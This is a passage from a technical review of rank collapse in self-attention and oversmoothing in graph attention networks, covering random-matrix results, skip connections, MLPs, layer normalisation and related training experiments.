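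The proof also treats the exponentials of the scores as independent, but scores in the same row share a query, and the whole score matrix S has rank at most d_k. For small scores, A is approximately the uniform matrix plus S/n. If d_k stays fixed while n grows, the nonzero singular values of S/n approach σ_qk²/√d_k rather than zero, where σ_qk is the standard deviation of the random query and key weights. With σ_qk = 1 and d_k = 64, this limit is 0.125. The second singular value of A is still much smaller than the first, but it stops shrinking as n grows.

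Li and Yao (2026), in *Spectral Degeneration of Self-Attention under Isotropic Score Geometry*, also consider independence a strong assumption. They credit Hayase and colleagues (2026) with including the dependence between scores, though again only for randomly initialised networks.

In experiments, Nait Saada and colleagues found a large gap between the first two singular values even when the tokens were not orthogonal. The gap appeared in an untrained RoBERTa model reading ordinary text, whose token vectors were far from orthogonal, and in TinyBERT when the input had more tokens than the model's 312 dimensions.

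Their theory of deep networks draws an independent random attention matrix for each layer, so the tokens don't affect the matrices and the feedback that Dong and colleagues describe is absent. Each layer then shrinks the minor directions by a factor that depends on n but not on how similar the tokens already are, as in the classical theory. The feedback does appear in their simulation of actual softmax attention with 200 tokens, where the matrices of deep layers approach uniform attention.

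Another of their experiments shows a weakness of stable rank as a measure of collapse. They replaced every attention matrix with the identity, so no token received information from another. The stable rank still fell with depth, because products of random value matrices stretch one direction more than the rest. Tokens that attend only to themselves can therefore line up along one direction without becoming equal.

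Nait Saada and colleagues propose subtracting 1/n from every entry of A, which removes the dominant direction. The stable rank of the output then grows in proportion to n. The rows of the new matrix sum to zero instead of one, so the theory of stochastic products no longer applies. In deep networks, the subtraction slows rank collapse but does not stop it.

### Scores with structure

Li and Yao replace random scores with a model intended for trained networks. They take the singular values s_1 ≥ s_2 ≥ … of the score matrix, place them on the diagonal of an otherwise zero matrix, and apply the softmax to each row. Token i then gives itself the weight

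A_ii = e^(s_i)/(e^(s_i) + n − 1)

and divides the rest equally among the other tokens. The outcome depends on whether s_i is above or below ln n, which is about 6.9 for 1,024 tokens. At s_i = 10, the token keeps 96% of its attention for itself. At s_i = 3, it keeps 2% and its row is almost uniform.

Under the model's assumptions, k of the singular values (the spikes) lie well above ln n, and the rest (the bulk) lie well below it. The score matrix has rank at most d_k, so there are at most d_k spikes, however long the text. The k tokens with spikes keep their own directions, and all other tokens share one averaging direction. If k is fixed and the bulk stays bounded, the stable rank of A therefore approaches k + 1.

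With a causal mask, token i averages over only the first i tokens, so different tokens get different averages even if all scores are zero. In that case, the squared entries of the matrix sum to 1 + ½ + … + 1/n, or about 6.8 for 512 tokens, compared with 1 without a mask. Li and Yao prove that the stable rank grows like ln n when the number of spikes is fixed and the bulk is bounded.

| Result | What it describes | Main assumption | Rate |
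|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Token deviation over L layers | Small initial deviation, bounded weights | Size is cubed at each layer, times c |
| Nait Saada and colleagues | One random attention matrix | Independent exponentiated scores | Second singular value falls as 1/√n |
| Li and Yao, no mask | One attention matrix from diagonal scores | k spikes above ln n, bounded bulk | Stable rank approaches k + 1 |
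| Li and Yao, causal mask | One attention matrix from diagonal scores | Same, with the spikes at the first positions | Stable rank grows like ln n |

In Li and Yao's model, the stable rank can be low even when the rows differ. With two spikes and no mask, the stable rank is about 3 regardless of the number of tokens, but two of the rows put nearly all their weight on different tokens, so κ is close to 1. The rows become nearly identical, as they do in the random model, only when there are no spikes.

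The diagonal form is also a strong simplification, as Li and Yao discuss, because the singular values of the scores do not determine those of the attention matrix. In their counterexample, one score matrix has 2 ln n in a corner and zeros elsewhere, and another has (2 ln n)/n in every entry. Both have the singular values 2 ln n, 0, …, 0. The first gives an attention matrix with two singular values close to 1, while the second gives exactly uniform attention, which has rank one.

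Li and Yao compared the model with the heads of GPT-2, a language model with a causal mask. They averaged the differences between the ordered singular values of the actual and the modelled attention matrices. The median of this average fell from 0.30 for texts of 64 tokens to 0.09 for 1,024 tokens. But most of the singular values are small in both kinds of matrix, so the average can be low even when the few that matter most differ greatly. At 1,024 tokens, the median stable rank was 1.18 for the actual matrices and 27.5 for the model.

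The figure of 1.18, measured on the intact, trained network, means that a typical attention matrix in GPT-2 is much closer to rank one than the model predicts. But κ need not be small. One token with an unusual attention pattern hardly affects the stable rank, which sums over all tokens, but it can bring κ close to 1, because that only requires two rows that barely overlap.

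## How skip connections, MLPs and normalisation counter collapse, 2021–2026

A complete transformer layer adds skip connections, MLPs and layer normalisation to pure attention. Researchers have disagreed about how much each one counters rank collapse, partly because they measured collapse in different ways.

### Paths that skip layers

In a network with skip connections, a path can bypass a layer instead of going through one of its heads. With L layers of H heads, Dong and colleagues count

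(L choose l) H^l

paths that go through exactly l heads. Without skip connections, every path has length L. A model with six layers of two heads, which they used in one experiment, has 729 paths. One has length 0 and carries the input through unchanged, 12 have length 1, and 240 have length 4, the most common length.

By the cubic bound for pure attention, long paths lose the differences between tokens very quickly, so Dong and colleagues suspected that the short paths keep a transformer from collapsing. They proved only that, for infinitely many choices of weights, the token deviation of the output is at least as large as that of the input, at any depth. Their example sets every value matrix to zero, so attention contributes nothing and each layer returns its input. This proves that not all networks with skip connections collapse, but it doesn't cover random or trained weights. They left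 a tight lower bound as an open problem.

Dong and colleagues also tested the idea on small six-layer networks with three tasks: memorising random binary labels for every token of 500 English sentences, sorting eight letters alphabetically, and deciding which of ten points in the plane lie on their convex hull, the outline of the smallest convex shape containing them all. After training, they drew random sets of paths of a given length, summed their outputs and measured the accuracy of predictions made from that sum alone.

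Paths of length 1 reached accuracies above 0.8 for memorisation, 0.6 for sorting and 0.65 for the convex hull. Long paths did little better than guessing. The path of length 0 was useless too, since it carries no information from other tokens.

So the long paths can't do the task alone. It is less clear whether the network could do without them, because training optimised the sum of all paths, and the long ones may correct errors in the short ones. A short path also differs from a shallow network, because its attention matrices still depend on all earlier layers, including the ones it bypasses.

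### Why a skip connection is not half an identity

Rollout represents a layer with a skip connection by ½(I + A). The actual layer computes X + AXW, and the matrix W can change the outcome completely. In the simplest case, W multiplies every vector by the same number w:

X′ = X + wAX

Since A**1** = **1**, this layer multiplies whatever the tokens have in common by 1 + w. If a difference between tokens is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue λ, the layer multiplies it by 1 + λw. Relative to the common part, the difference changes by a factor of

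(1 + λw)/(1 + w)

The 3 × 3 example matrix from the earlier sections has the eigenvector (1, 0, −1), a difference between the first and third tokens, with eigenvalue λ = 0.5. The table shows how this difference changes for two values of w.

| | w = 1 | w = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Common part, factor per layer | 2 | 0.5 |
| Difference, factor per layer | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Difference relative to common part, per layer | 0.75 | 1.5 |
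| Difference after 12 layers | 130 | 0.032 |
| Relative difference after 12 layers | 0.032 | 130 |

With w = 1, the relative difference shrinks by a factor of 0.75 per layer, as in rollout. With w = −0.5, each layer subtracts half of the attention average from every token. The common part then shrinks faster than the difference, so the relative difference grows.

Dividing the layer by 1 + w gives (1 − α)I + αA with α = w/(1 + w). For w = −0.5, the attention weight α is −1 and the matrix is 2I − A, which has negative entries, so the theory of stochastic matrices doesn't cover it. Rollout ignores W, so it is the same for both networks, with κ = 0.032 after 12 layers, even though the relative difference vanishes in one and explodes in the other.

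The table also shows that absolute and relative deviation can move in opposite directions. With w = 1, the tokens end up 130 times further apart but point in nearly the same direction, whereas with w = −0.5 they move closer together while their directions diverge. Layer normalisation removes differences in overall length, so relative deviation is usually more informative in networks that use it.

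Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024), in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, extend this calculation to any matrix W, for a network that repeats one layer without normalisation or MLPs. If W has eigenvalues h, the layer has an eigenvalue 1 + hλ for each pair of h and λ. At great depth, the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value dominates.

- If every h is positive, the dominant eigenvalue has λ = 1, and all tokens approach the same direction.
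- If every h lies between −1 and 0, the dominant eigenvalue has the smallest λ, and the relative deviation doesn't vanish.

(The argument treats the eigenvalues of A as real, which its stated assumptions don't guarantee.)

Tokens can stay different while the rank collapses. The example matrix has a third eigenvalue, 0.3, which for w = −0.5 gives a factor of 0.85 per layer. The other two eigenvalues give smaller factors, 0.75 and 0.5, so after many layers the three tokens become multiples of a single vector in the proportions 3 : −4 : 3. Token 2 points the opposite way from tokens 1 and 3, but all three lie on one line, so X approaches rank one. Dovonon and colleagues show that this happens whenever a single eigenvalue dominates.

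Dovonon and colleagues found that trained models differ in whether their tokens become more similar with depth. Tokens became more similar in four image models trained on ImageNet and less similar in a small model trained on CIFAR-100. In a small BERT model, the similarity went up and down.

They then restricted the eigenvalues of W during training, either to between −1 and 0 or to between 0 and 1. On CIFAR-100, token similarity changed as the theory predicts, but on ImageNet the restriction had little effect on the relative deviation. Layer normalisation may be one reason, because it multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight before W acts. In a separate test with repeated layers, negative weights reversed the effect of the restriction.

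### Shrinking each layer's contribution

In the example above, each layer contributes the same share however many layers there are, so the effect compounds. A common remedy is to make the contributions smaller in deeper networks. Suppose the attention weight in rollout is 1/L instead of ½. If every attention matrix has the same coefficient κ, each factor has a coefficient of at most 1 − (1 − κ)/L, and over L layers

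(1 − (1 − κ)/L)^L → e^(−(1−κ))

For κ = 0.5, the limit is about 0.61. The bound is exact for the example matrix, as it was with an attention weight of ½. After 12 layers, 60% of the difference remains, compared with 3% with a weight of ½.

When attention has a weight of 1/L in each of L layers, the average path takes one attention step regardless of depth, and about 1/e (37%) of the total weight is on the path that takes none. With many tokens, this share alone keeps the product's κ from falling much below 0.37, even if attention is uniform in every layer.

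In *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022) study how fast each layer's attention contribution must shrink to keep the token vectors themselves apart in a network with random initial weights. In their model, each layer multiplies its attention output by a factor a before adding it to the skip path. They assume that attention is uniform, which they justify for random weights when the query and key vectors have very many entries.

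Uniform attention adds the same vector to every token, namely the mean token multiplied by a random value matrix, so the differences between tokens stay as they were. The squared length of the mean token, however, grows by an expected factor of 1 + a² per layer. (Noci and colleagues also include MLPs, but without their nonlinearity, so these enlarge the mean and the differences equally on average.)

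With a = 1, the squared length of the common part doubles at every layer. If many tokens of equal length start with an average correlation of 0.1, their correlation after 12 layers is 0.998. With a = 1/√L, the correlation is about 0.22 after 12 layers and stays below 0.24 at any depth. Noci and colleagues prove that, in general, the correlation tends to 1 with a fixed a despite the skip connections, while scaling a in proportion to 1/√L keeps it below 1.

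This does not contradict the claim by Dong and colleagues that skip connections prevent collapse, because the two results concern different quantities. In the calculation above, the absolute deviation never shrinks, but the relative deviation goes to zero because the common part grows without limit.

The two calculations also need different scalings, 1/L for rollout and 1/√L for random networks. In rollout, all contributions are positive and add up directly. Random value matrices send the contributions of different layers in unrelated directions, so only their squared lengths add up. A network scaled by 1/√L can therefore have distinct tokens even though its rollout has collapsed. Even with a matching attention weight of 1/√L in the rollout, uniform attention would give κ = (1 − 1/√L)^L, or about 0.00003 for 100 layers, while the token deviation would not shrink at all.

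Collapse at initialisation also makes a network hard to train. If all token vectors are identical, the attention weights don't affect the output, so the gradients for the query and key matrices are zero. For random tokens with correlation ρ, Noci and colleagues calculate that the expected squared gradient of the attention output with respect to the query matrix is proportional to (1 − ρ)². At ρ = 0.9 it is a hundred times smaller than at ρ = 0. The gradient for the value matrix instead grows with ρ.

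They tested the scaling on German-to-English translation with a six-layer encoder and a six-layer decoder. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores overlap with reference translations.

| Training method | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent with layer normalisation | 31.4 |
| Plain gradient descent, no normalisation, 1/√L scaling | 32.8 |
| The same, with rescaled attention scores | 35.7 |
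| Adam with layer normalisation | 35.4 |

Adam is an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight separately. Plain gradient descent matched it only after Noci and colleagues also multiplied the attention scores by a constant to adjust the query and key gradients. The scaling by itself accounted for only about a third of the improvement.

*Transformers Get Stable* (2024) also finds that 1/√N scaling, where N is the number of layers, prevents collapse at initialisation. It finds that dropout, which sets random entries to zero during training, does too. But dropout picks different entries for each token, so it would separate even identical tokens, and the differences it creates carry no information about the input.

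### Where the normalisation sits

The position of layer normalisation has an effect similar to explicit scaling. The original transformer normalises after adding the skip path (Post-LN), so each layer's output has a constant size relative to that path. Many later language models instead normalise the input of each attention or MLP step (Pre-LN) and leave the skip path unnormalised. The skip path then grows as it accumulates earlier outputs, while each new output stays about the same size, so deeper layers contribute relatively less.

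In a rough calculation with uniform attention and no MLPs, again starting from 0.1, the correlation between tokens reaches 0.998 after 12 layers with Post-LN, the same as without normalisation. With Pre-LN it reaches about 0.89. Noci and colleagues also saw a slower rise with Pre-LN in their simulations. Once they applied the 1/√L scaling, the position of the normalisation hardly mattered.

Everett (2026), in *Transforming Rank*, reports a related pattern for MLP blocks with initial weights. The rank of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of a network's output with respect to its input, collapses with depth for Post-LN and levels off for Pre-LN. This rank does not measure how similar the tokens are. The paper also identifies a drawback of strong skip paths, which preserve rank by routing the gradient around the layers. This makes the layers less likely to build on one another, and the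 network behaves more like a collection of shallow ones.

It is also possible to strengthen the skip path directly. Arangath Joseph, Zeilinger and colleagues (2024), in *Lambda-Skip Connections*, multiply it by a constant s, so that a layer computes sX + AXW and then normalises each token. They prove that the squared token deviation after L layers is at least q^L times its initial value if

s² > q(SC + |s|)²

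where S and C are upper bounds on the Frobenius norms of the value and attention matrices. This condition forces q to be less than 1, so the guaranteed deviation itself shrinks exponentially with depth.

The theorem also has a much stricter condition: the initial deviation must exceed a threshold. If the n tokens have unit length, their squared deviation is at most n, and the threshold is below n only if s is larger than 2dSC. Because C is at least 1 for any row-stochastic matrix, s must exceed 1,536 for tokens of width d = 768 and S = 1, whereas an ordinary skip connection has s = 1. The result proves that a strong enough skip path prevents complete collapse at a given depth, but it doesn't explain why ordinary skip connections work. Arangath Joseph and colleagues cite earlier work on image networks in which s = 1 was usually the best choice for training.

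### What an MLP can and cannot do

Although an MLP can't mix tokens, it can move them further apart. The Lipschitz constant of an MLP is the largest factor by which it can multiply the distance between two inputs. Dong and colleagues show that if every layer has an MLP with Lipschitz constant Λ, the constant c in the cubic bound becomes cΛ.

The theorem then guarantees collapse only for deviations below 1/√(cΛ). With c = 0.5, an MLP with Λ = 100 lowers this limit from 1.41 to 0.14. As with larger value matrices, this only weakens an upper bound. No such MLP can stop the collapse below this limit, because attention cubes the small deviation and the MLP can only multiply it by a fixed factor.

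An MLP can also raise the rank, which no linear map applied to each token can do. The tokens (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) form a matrix of rank one. If an MLP keeps the first coordinate and replaces the second coordinate y with max(0, y − 2), the tokens become (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 1), which form a matrix of rank two.

However, an MLP must give identical tokens identical outputs, so it can amplify a difference between tokens only if something else, such as a skip connection, has preserved that difference.

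Dong and colleagues added skip connections and MLPs to their experiment with two points moving along a circle, in which pure attention had drawn the points together. Either component stopped the convergence or greatly slowed it. The skip connection also made the points move more slowly along their paths, because adding the input back favours staying in place. MLPs did not have this side effect, but large Lipschitz constants make a model more sensitive to small changes in its input.

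Dovonon and colleagues calculated how each type of component changed the tokens in seven trained models. MLPs increased the relative deviation in six of them, while attention reduced it in five. But MLPs also reduced the effective rank, a smooth count of the directions that the tokens span, in six of the seven. So MLPs in these models seem to push tokens apart mainly along a few directions.

### The dispute over layer normalisation

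Dong and colleagues argued in 2021 that layer normalisation doesn't help prevent collapse. They wrote the normalisation as a matrix that multiplies the tokens on the right, merged this matrix with the value matrix, and pointed out that right multiplication can't raise the rank.

Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*, found an error in this argument. Layer normalisation rescales each token by its own length, so it multiplies X on the left by a diagonal matrix D, which can't be merged with the value matrix. Instead, D changes the averaging matrix A into DA, whose rows generally don't sum to one, so the classical theorems about stochastic products no longer apply directly.

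Multiplying by D doesn't raise the rank either, since it only makes each row longer or shorter. Over many layers, though, it can restore differences that averaging has reduced. For example, if two tokens x and −x of unit length each give weight 0.75 to themselves and 0.25 to the other, attention with W = I turns them into ½x and −½x. Normalisation then stretches them back to x and −x at every layer, so they never collapse.

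However, this balance is unstable. If the tokens are not exactly opposite, they share a small component. Averaging preserves that component and shrinks the rest, so the shared component is larger after normalisation. Eventually it dominates and the tokens converge.

Wu and colleagues prove that tokens converge exponentially to a single vector when the value matrices are orthogonal, meaning that they preserve all lengths and angles. They assume that the tokens are initially linearly independent and that information can flow between any two of them, directly or through others. Linear independence implies that all tokens lie on the same side of some plane through the origin, so their averages can't cancel to zero. It also limits the number of tokens to the number of dimensions. If no two tokens are initially more than 90° apart, the result holds without linear independence and also covers causal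 masks.

Other value matrices can keep the tokens apart. Wu and colleagues construct an example with two tokens in two dimensions and a causal mask. Token 1 attends only to itself because of the mask, and token 2 gives weight ½ to each token because the query and key matrices are zero. The value matrix sends (p, q) to (p, q + wp), where w is greater than 1.

With w = 2, the second coordinate of token 1 grows steadily relative to the first. If the first coordinate is positive, the token turns towards (0, 1). Once it is there, attention and the value matrix turn token 2, at (p, q), into

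½(p, q + 1 + 2p)

The 1 is the pull of token 1, and the 2p comes from the value matrix. They cancel if p = −½, leaving ½(p, q). Normalisation doubles this, so token 2 returns to where it was. Without normalisation, token 2 would be half as long in the next layer, and the two terms would no longer cancel.

One such resting point is (−0.50, −0.87), about 150° from token 1, and it attracts nearby tokens. If token 2 starts at (−0.8, −0.6), it is within 0.002 of this point after three layers.

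For longer texts with a causal mask, Wu and colleagues show that some choice of weights gives at least 2^k resting configurations of every rank k from one to the smaller of n and d. They also show that the tokens avoid collapse for a range of inputs, not just isolated ones. Their proof considers the tokens in order and, for simplicity, assumes that all tokens before the current one have settled. In simulations, only a small range of starting positions led to each configuration.

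This example shows that normalisation can matter, but its weights were specially chosen, so it doesn't show how much normalisation matters in practice. Wu and colleagues therefore measured the token deviation in variants of BERT on 3,000 excerpts from Wikipedia. In networks with random weights, adding normalisation to pure attention was enough to keep the deviation well above zero. Part of this effect may come from the vectors' length rather than their direction, because Wu and colleagues measured the absolute deviation, and normalisation stops the vectors from shrinking.

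In deep networks with skip connections but no normalisation, the deviation became unstable, but in complete transformers it stayed fairly steady. In trained BERT, GPT-2, T5 and ALBERT models, tokens kept full rank throughout, although their directions became more alike with depth.

The measurements by Dovonon and colleagues also suggest a role for normalisation, which raised the effective rank in all seven of their models. Rescaling tokens does not change their exact rank, so they must have become more evenly spread over directions they already spanned. This can happen when normalisation shortens a few tokens that were much longer than the rest.

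### Weakening the skip connections during training

Dong and colleagues removed the skip connections from trained models, so the remaining weights could not adapt. In *Force without transmission*, Hofmann and Mäder avoided this problem by weakening the skip connections gradually during training. They used small Pre-LN language models with 12 or 24 layers and multiplied each skip path by a factor s, which stayed at 1 for the first 1,500 training steps and then fell to 0.02 by step 3,000.

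They counted a network as collapsed when the stable rank of its last layer, computed after subtracting the mean token, fell below 1.5. A value of 1 means that the differences between tokens all lie along one line, whatever their size.

In preliminary runs, surprisingly little of the skip path was enough to prevent collapse. No network collapsed with s above 0.03, and at 12 layers 0.03 itself was enough. Short paths alone can't easily explain this. A 12-layer model has 24 skip connections, one for each attention step and one for each MLP, so at s = 0.1 the path that bypasses everything carries only 10^(−24) times the input. The trained attention and MLP weights must have kept the tokens apart largely by themselves.

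At s = 0.02, all ten networks in the main study collapsed. Their loss, the average prediction error, was 7.55–7.63 nats once the collapse had settled. A model that predicts from token frequencies alone has a loss of 7.64, and healthy networks did better by 1.73–1.94 nats. Attention in the collapsed networks had become almost uniform, with an entropy of 0.94–0.99 on a scale where 1 means equal weight on all tokens, compared with 0.65–0.69 in healthy networks.

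Two of the ten networks, both with 12 layers, recovered before Hofmann and Mäder could begin any treatment. The other eight remained collapsed through 4,000 more training steps, as did all ten networks in a replication.

Hofmann and Mäder then tried to repair the eight networks by adding training-loss terms that reward a higher rank or penalise similar token directions, while keeping s at 0.02. The gradient of one term fades as the rank approaches 1, while that of another does not. None of the 40 runs restored the rank, and neither did versions of the terms up to ten times stronger.

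The gradients explain why. The non-fading term's total gradient was about 9% as large as the language task's, but very little of it reached the last layers, where the tokens lost their remaining differences. The task's gradient didn't help, because in 17 of the 18 collapsed networks from both studies, the query and key weights of every layer received gradients below 10^(−6), compared with 0.03–0.05 in healthy networks. Noci and colleagues had derived this vanishing gradient for random weights, and here it appeared in networks that had already learned to predict text.

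Gradually raising s back to 1 restored the rank in all 18 networks. In a separate test, Hofmann and Mäder set s to 1 in a single step, which multiplied the query and key gradients by about ten million before any weight had changed.

Networks needed a much stronger skip path to recover from collapse than to stay healthy. Of the eight networks in the main study, two recovered when s jumped to 0.1, seven at 0.3, and all eight at 0.6. Delay made recovery harder. Four of the five 24-layer networks recovered at s = 0.3 if s was raised immediately, but none did after 500 or more further steps in the collapsed state. Even networks that regained their rank still had a loss 0.21–0.56 nats above that of healthy networks, perhaps partly because they had lost training time.

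A collapse with a different cause did not need this repair. Hofmann and Mäder left the skip connections intact in eight healthy 24-layer networks and multiplied the learning rate by 16 for 200 steps. The rank fell below the same threshold, but the query and key weights still received far larger gradients than in the networks with weak skip paths. All eight regained their rank without treatment. When they multiplied the learning rate by 32, the rank rose again but did not reach the recovery threshold within 4,000 steps.

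## Oversmoothing in attention-based graph networks, 2018–2026

Many graph neural networks lack the skip connections that transformers have, so the theory of repeated averaging applies to them more directly. These networks process data whose items are linked, such as papers that cite one another or atoms joined by bonds. Each item is a node with a vector. In every layer, each node averages its neighbours' vectors, a step called message passing, and the layer then transforms the result.

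Deep graph networks perform badly. The graph convolutional network (GCN), introduced in 2017, did best with two or three layers on its original test data. Oversmoothing became the standard explanation, because a network can't assign nodes to different classes once their vectors are the same. Researchers first argued over whether attention could prevent oversmoothing, and later over whether oversmoothing was the real cause of the bad results.

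### Averaging along the edges of a graph

A layer of an attention-based graph network computes

X′ = σ(PXW)

where W is a learned matrix and σ is an activation function that acts on every entry separately. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. P is the attention matrix. The layer first gives every edge a score Ψ(x_iW, x_jW), where Ψ is called the attention function. It then applies the softmax to the scores of each node's neighbours, so P is row-stochastic and has zeros wherever the graph has no edge. In the graph attention network (GAT), Ψ places the two vectors end to end, takes their dot product with a learned vector and applies a leaky ReLU.

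A GCN uses fixed weights instead. It counts each node as its own neighbour and gives the edge between i and j the weight 1/√((d_i + 1)(d_j + 1)), where d_i is the number of other neighbours of node i. The weight matrix is symmetric, but its rows generally don't sum to one. The random-walk GCN, a variant, gives all neighbours of a node equal weight, as attention does when its scores are constant.

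Take three nodes in a line, with edges 1–2 and 2–3 and a self-loop at each node. The random-walk matrix has the rows

(½, ½, 0)
(⅓, ⅓, ⅓)
(0, ½, ½)

and the eigenvalues 1, ½ and −1/6. The eigenvector for ½ is (1, 0, −1), so averaging halves the difference between the end nodes in every layer.

### Results for fixed weights

Cai and Wang (2020), in *A Note on Over-Smoothing for Graph Neural Networks*, credit Li and colleagues with first drawing attention to the problem in 2018. Li and colleagues studied the averaging alone. Oono and Suzuki added weights and activations in *Graph Neural Networks Exponentially Lose Expressive Power for Node Classification* (2019). They measured the distance of X from the nearest matrix in which every node has the same vector multiplied by √(d_i + 1). Each part of a GCN layer changes this distance by a limited factor:

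- Averaging multiplies it by at most λ, the second-largest absolute eigenvalue of the averaging matrix.
- The weight matrix multiplies it by at most s, its largest singular value.
- ReLU does not increase it.

After L layers, the distance is therefore at most (sλ)^L times its initial value. For the three-node line, λ is ½, so the bound guarantees collapse if s stays below 2. The nodes then approach the proportions √2 : √3 : √2, which give a rank-one matrix whose rows are not identical.

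Cai and Wang obtained a similar bound for the Dirichlet energy, which sums the squared differences across edges after dividing each node's vector by the square root of its degree. Each layer multiplies the energy by at most (sλ)².

Both proofs need a fixed, symmetric matrix, whereas attention matrices are asymmetric and change with the input. Early experiments suggested that graph attention networks (GATs) oversmooth too, although this difference had led some researchers to hope that learned neighbour weights could keep nodes distinct. In a 40-layer test on a random graph of 100 nodes, *GREAD* (2022) found that the Dirichlet energy of both a GCN and a GAT fell to nearly zero within five layers. A proof of oversmoothing already existed for GATs without activations, but Wu and colleagues point out that it assumed every layer's attention matrix had the same stationary distribution, which is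 generally not the case.

### The 2023 theorem and its proof

In 2023, Wu and colleagues proved that attention does not prevent oversmoothing. They made four assumptions:

- The graph is connected and not bipartite, meaning that its nodes can't be split into two groups with edges only between the groups. Self-loops at every node also suffice.
- The attention function Ψ is continuous.
- If every weight is replaced by its absolute value, the products |W^(1)| … |W^(L)| stay bounded at all depths.
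- The activation satisfies σ(0) = 0 and 0 ≤ σ(x)/x ≤ 1 for every other x. ReLU, leaky ReLU and GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, all qualify.

The proof first shows that the node vectors stay bounded. An average can't exceed the largest of its terms, and the activation can't increase an absolute value, so only the weights can make the entries grow. The third assumption limits that growth.

Bounded vectors have bounded scores because Ψ is continuous. As shown earlier, bounded scores keep softmax weights away from zero, so every edge has weight at least some fixed ε > 0 in every layer. The same bound on the scores must hold in all layers, because growing score gaps can preserve differences between vectors, as in the earlier two-token example.

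The next step is to leave out the activations. Under the first assumption, there is a number T such that any node can reach any other in exactly T steps. Every entry of a product of T attention matrices is therefore at least ε^T, so Doeblin's bound gives κ ≤ 1 − nε^T for each block of T layers. (Wu and colleagues instead cite a theorem based on the Birkhoff coefficient.) The joint spectral radius ρ′, with the constant direction removed, is then below 1, and the differences between nodes decay exponentially. The guaranteed rate can be extremely slow, since ε^T is 10^(−20) when ε = 0.01 and T = 10.

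The activations make the layer nonlinear. To handle them, Wu and colleagues rewrite σ as multiplication. If y holds one coordinate of all nodes, then σ(y) = Dy, where D is a diagonal matrix with entries σ(y_i)/y_i between 0 and 1. For ReLU, an entry is 1 if y_i is positive and 0 if it is negative. Because each coordinate has its own D, the output is a sum over all routes through the coordinates, much like the earlier sum over paths through heads. Each route contributes a product of weights times

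D^(L)P^(L) … D^(1)P^(1)

applied to one column of the input.

The rows of DP can sum to less than one. Let δ_l be one minus the smallest entry of D^(l), and consider the node with that entry. Within T further layers, every node's weight on that node is at least ε^T, so all row sums are multiplied by at most 1 − ε^T δ_l. If the sum of the δ_l is infinite, the whole product tends to zero. If the sum is finite, the later matrices D are so close to the identity that the product behaves like a product of row-stochastic matrices, and its rows converge to each other. The differences between nodes disappear in both cases.

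### The extra condition for ReLU

This argument covers each sequence of matrices DP separately, which is not enough for a sum over many routes. At any depth, some sequence may have a D that differs from the identity only in the last layer, and that layer can create a new difference. Theorem 1 therefore adds a condition for networks with activations. For some fixed K and some δ < 1, each block of K layers must contain a layer in which every coordinate has at least one node with σ(y_i)/y_i ≤ δ. The deviation then satisfies

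‖res(X^L)‖_F ≤ Cq^L

for some constant C and some q < 1. For ReLU, the condition means that every coordinate must be negative at some node before the activation. GELU meets it automatically, because its ratio stays below a fixed number less than 1 for bounded inputs.

The proof for this case shows that the node vectors tend to zero, which is a stronger result than oversmoothing. This happens because the condition makes the δ_l sum to infinity, so the products tend to zero. The theorem is still correct, since vectors that all approach zero also approach each other, but it does not show that the nodes become similar relative to their size.

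### Checking the counterexample

A second theorem by Wu and colleagues drops the extra condition but gives no rate. It instead requires W to have non-negative entries, columns that sum to at most one, and a diagonal bounded away from zero. The pattern of zeros in W must also be symmetric, so that if coordinate i feeds into coordinate j, then j feeds into i. Any nonzero entries must stay above a fixed positive number in all layers.

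To show that the symmetry is necessary, they give an example with two nodes that attend equally to themselves and to each other. Node 1 has the vector (⅓, 1) and node 2 has (⅔, 1). The matrix W has the rows (⅔, 0) and (⅓, 1), so coordinate 2 feeds into coordinate 1 but not the other way round.

The average of the two vectors is (½, 1). Multiplying by W gives both nodes a first coordinate of ⅔·½ + ⅓·1 = ⅔ and a second coordinate of 1. To restore the original vectors, the activation must halve the first coordinate of node 1 and leave everything else unchanged, so D must have the diagonal (½, 1) for coordinate 1 and be the identity for coordinate 2. The paper prints these two matrices the wrong way round, and the printed versions do not restore the vectors. With the correct matrices, the difference of ⅓ between the nodes lasts forever, because coordinate 2 stays at 1 and adds ⅓ to coordinate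 1 at every layer.

An actual activation function could not do this, however, because it would have to map the same value, ⅔, to ⅓ at one node and to ⅔ at the other. The example therefore shows that symmetry is necessary for the matrix argument, but not that a real network would need it.

Giving each node a weight of ¾ on itself, instead of ½, repairs the example. The first coordinates before the activation are then 11/18 and 13/18, or about 0.61 and 0.72. A continuous activation can map these to ⅓ and ⅔ and leave 1 unchanged while still meeting the fourth assumption. So the original four assumptions do not guarantee oversmoothing, even in a real network.

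The repaired example needs an activation that rises three times as fast as its input between 0.61 and 0.72. ReLU and leaky ReLU never rise faster than their input, so they can't increase the spread of a coordinate across nodes. If every two nodes share a neighbour, as in a transformer without a mask, this property gives a shorter proof that the differences between nodes decay exponentially, without the extra condition and whether or not the vectors go to zero. By Markov's inequality, averaging multiplies each spread by at most κ(P) ≤ 1 − ε. The weights can then recombine the spreads, but the third assumption limits the weights' combined effect. On sparser graphs, κ can be 1 in every layer, so this proof doesn't apply.

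### How strict the bound on the weights is

Products of absolute weights can grow even when the network's signals do not. *The Oversmoothing Fallacy* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2025) notes that popular graph libraries use Glorot initialisation by default. For a 32 × 32 matrix, this draws each weight uniformly from about −0.31 to 0.31. The absolute values in a column add up to about 4.9 on average, so the column sums of the ten-matrix product |W^(1)| … |W^(10)| are around 8 million. In the product of the signed matrices, W^(1) … W^(10), positive and negative terms largely cancel.

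An infinitely deep network with such weights would violate the third assumption. A finite-depth network always has some bound, but the constant C in the theorem can then be so large that the result is uninformative for that network.

The theorem also does not cover networks with skip connections. A layer that computes X + PXW does not have the form σ(PXW) that the theorem assumes. As in transformers, a suitable W can make the differences between nodes' features grow relative to the part they share.

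### Does attention at least slow oversmoothing?

Wu and colleagues compare attention with graph convolution through the joint spectral radius. The random-walk matrix belongs to the set of attention matrices that the theorem covers, and repeating it shrinks differences by a factor of λ per layer. The worst case can't be faster than this, so

λ ≤ ρ′ < 1

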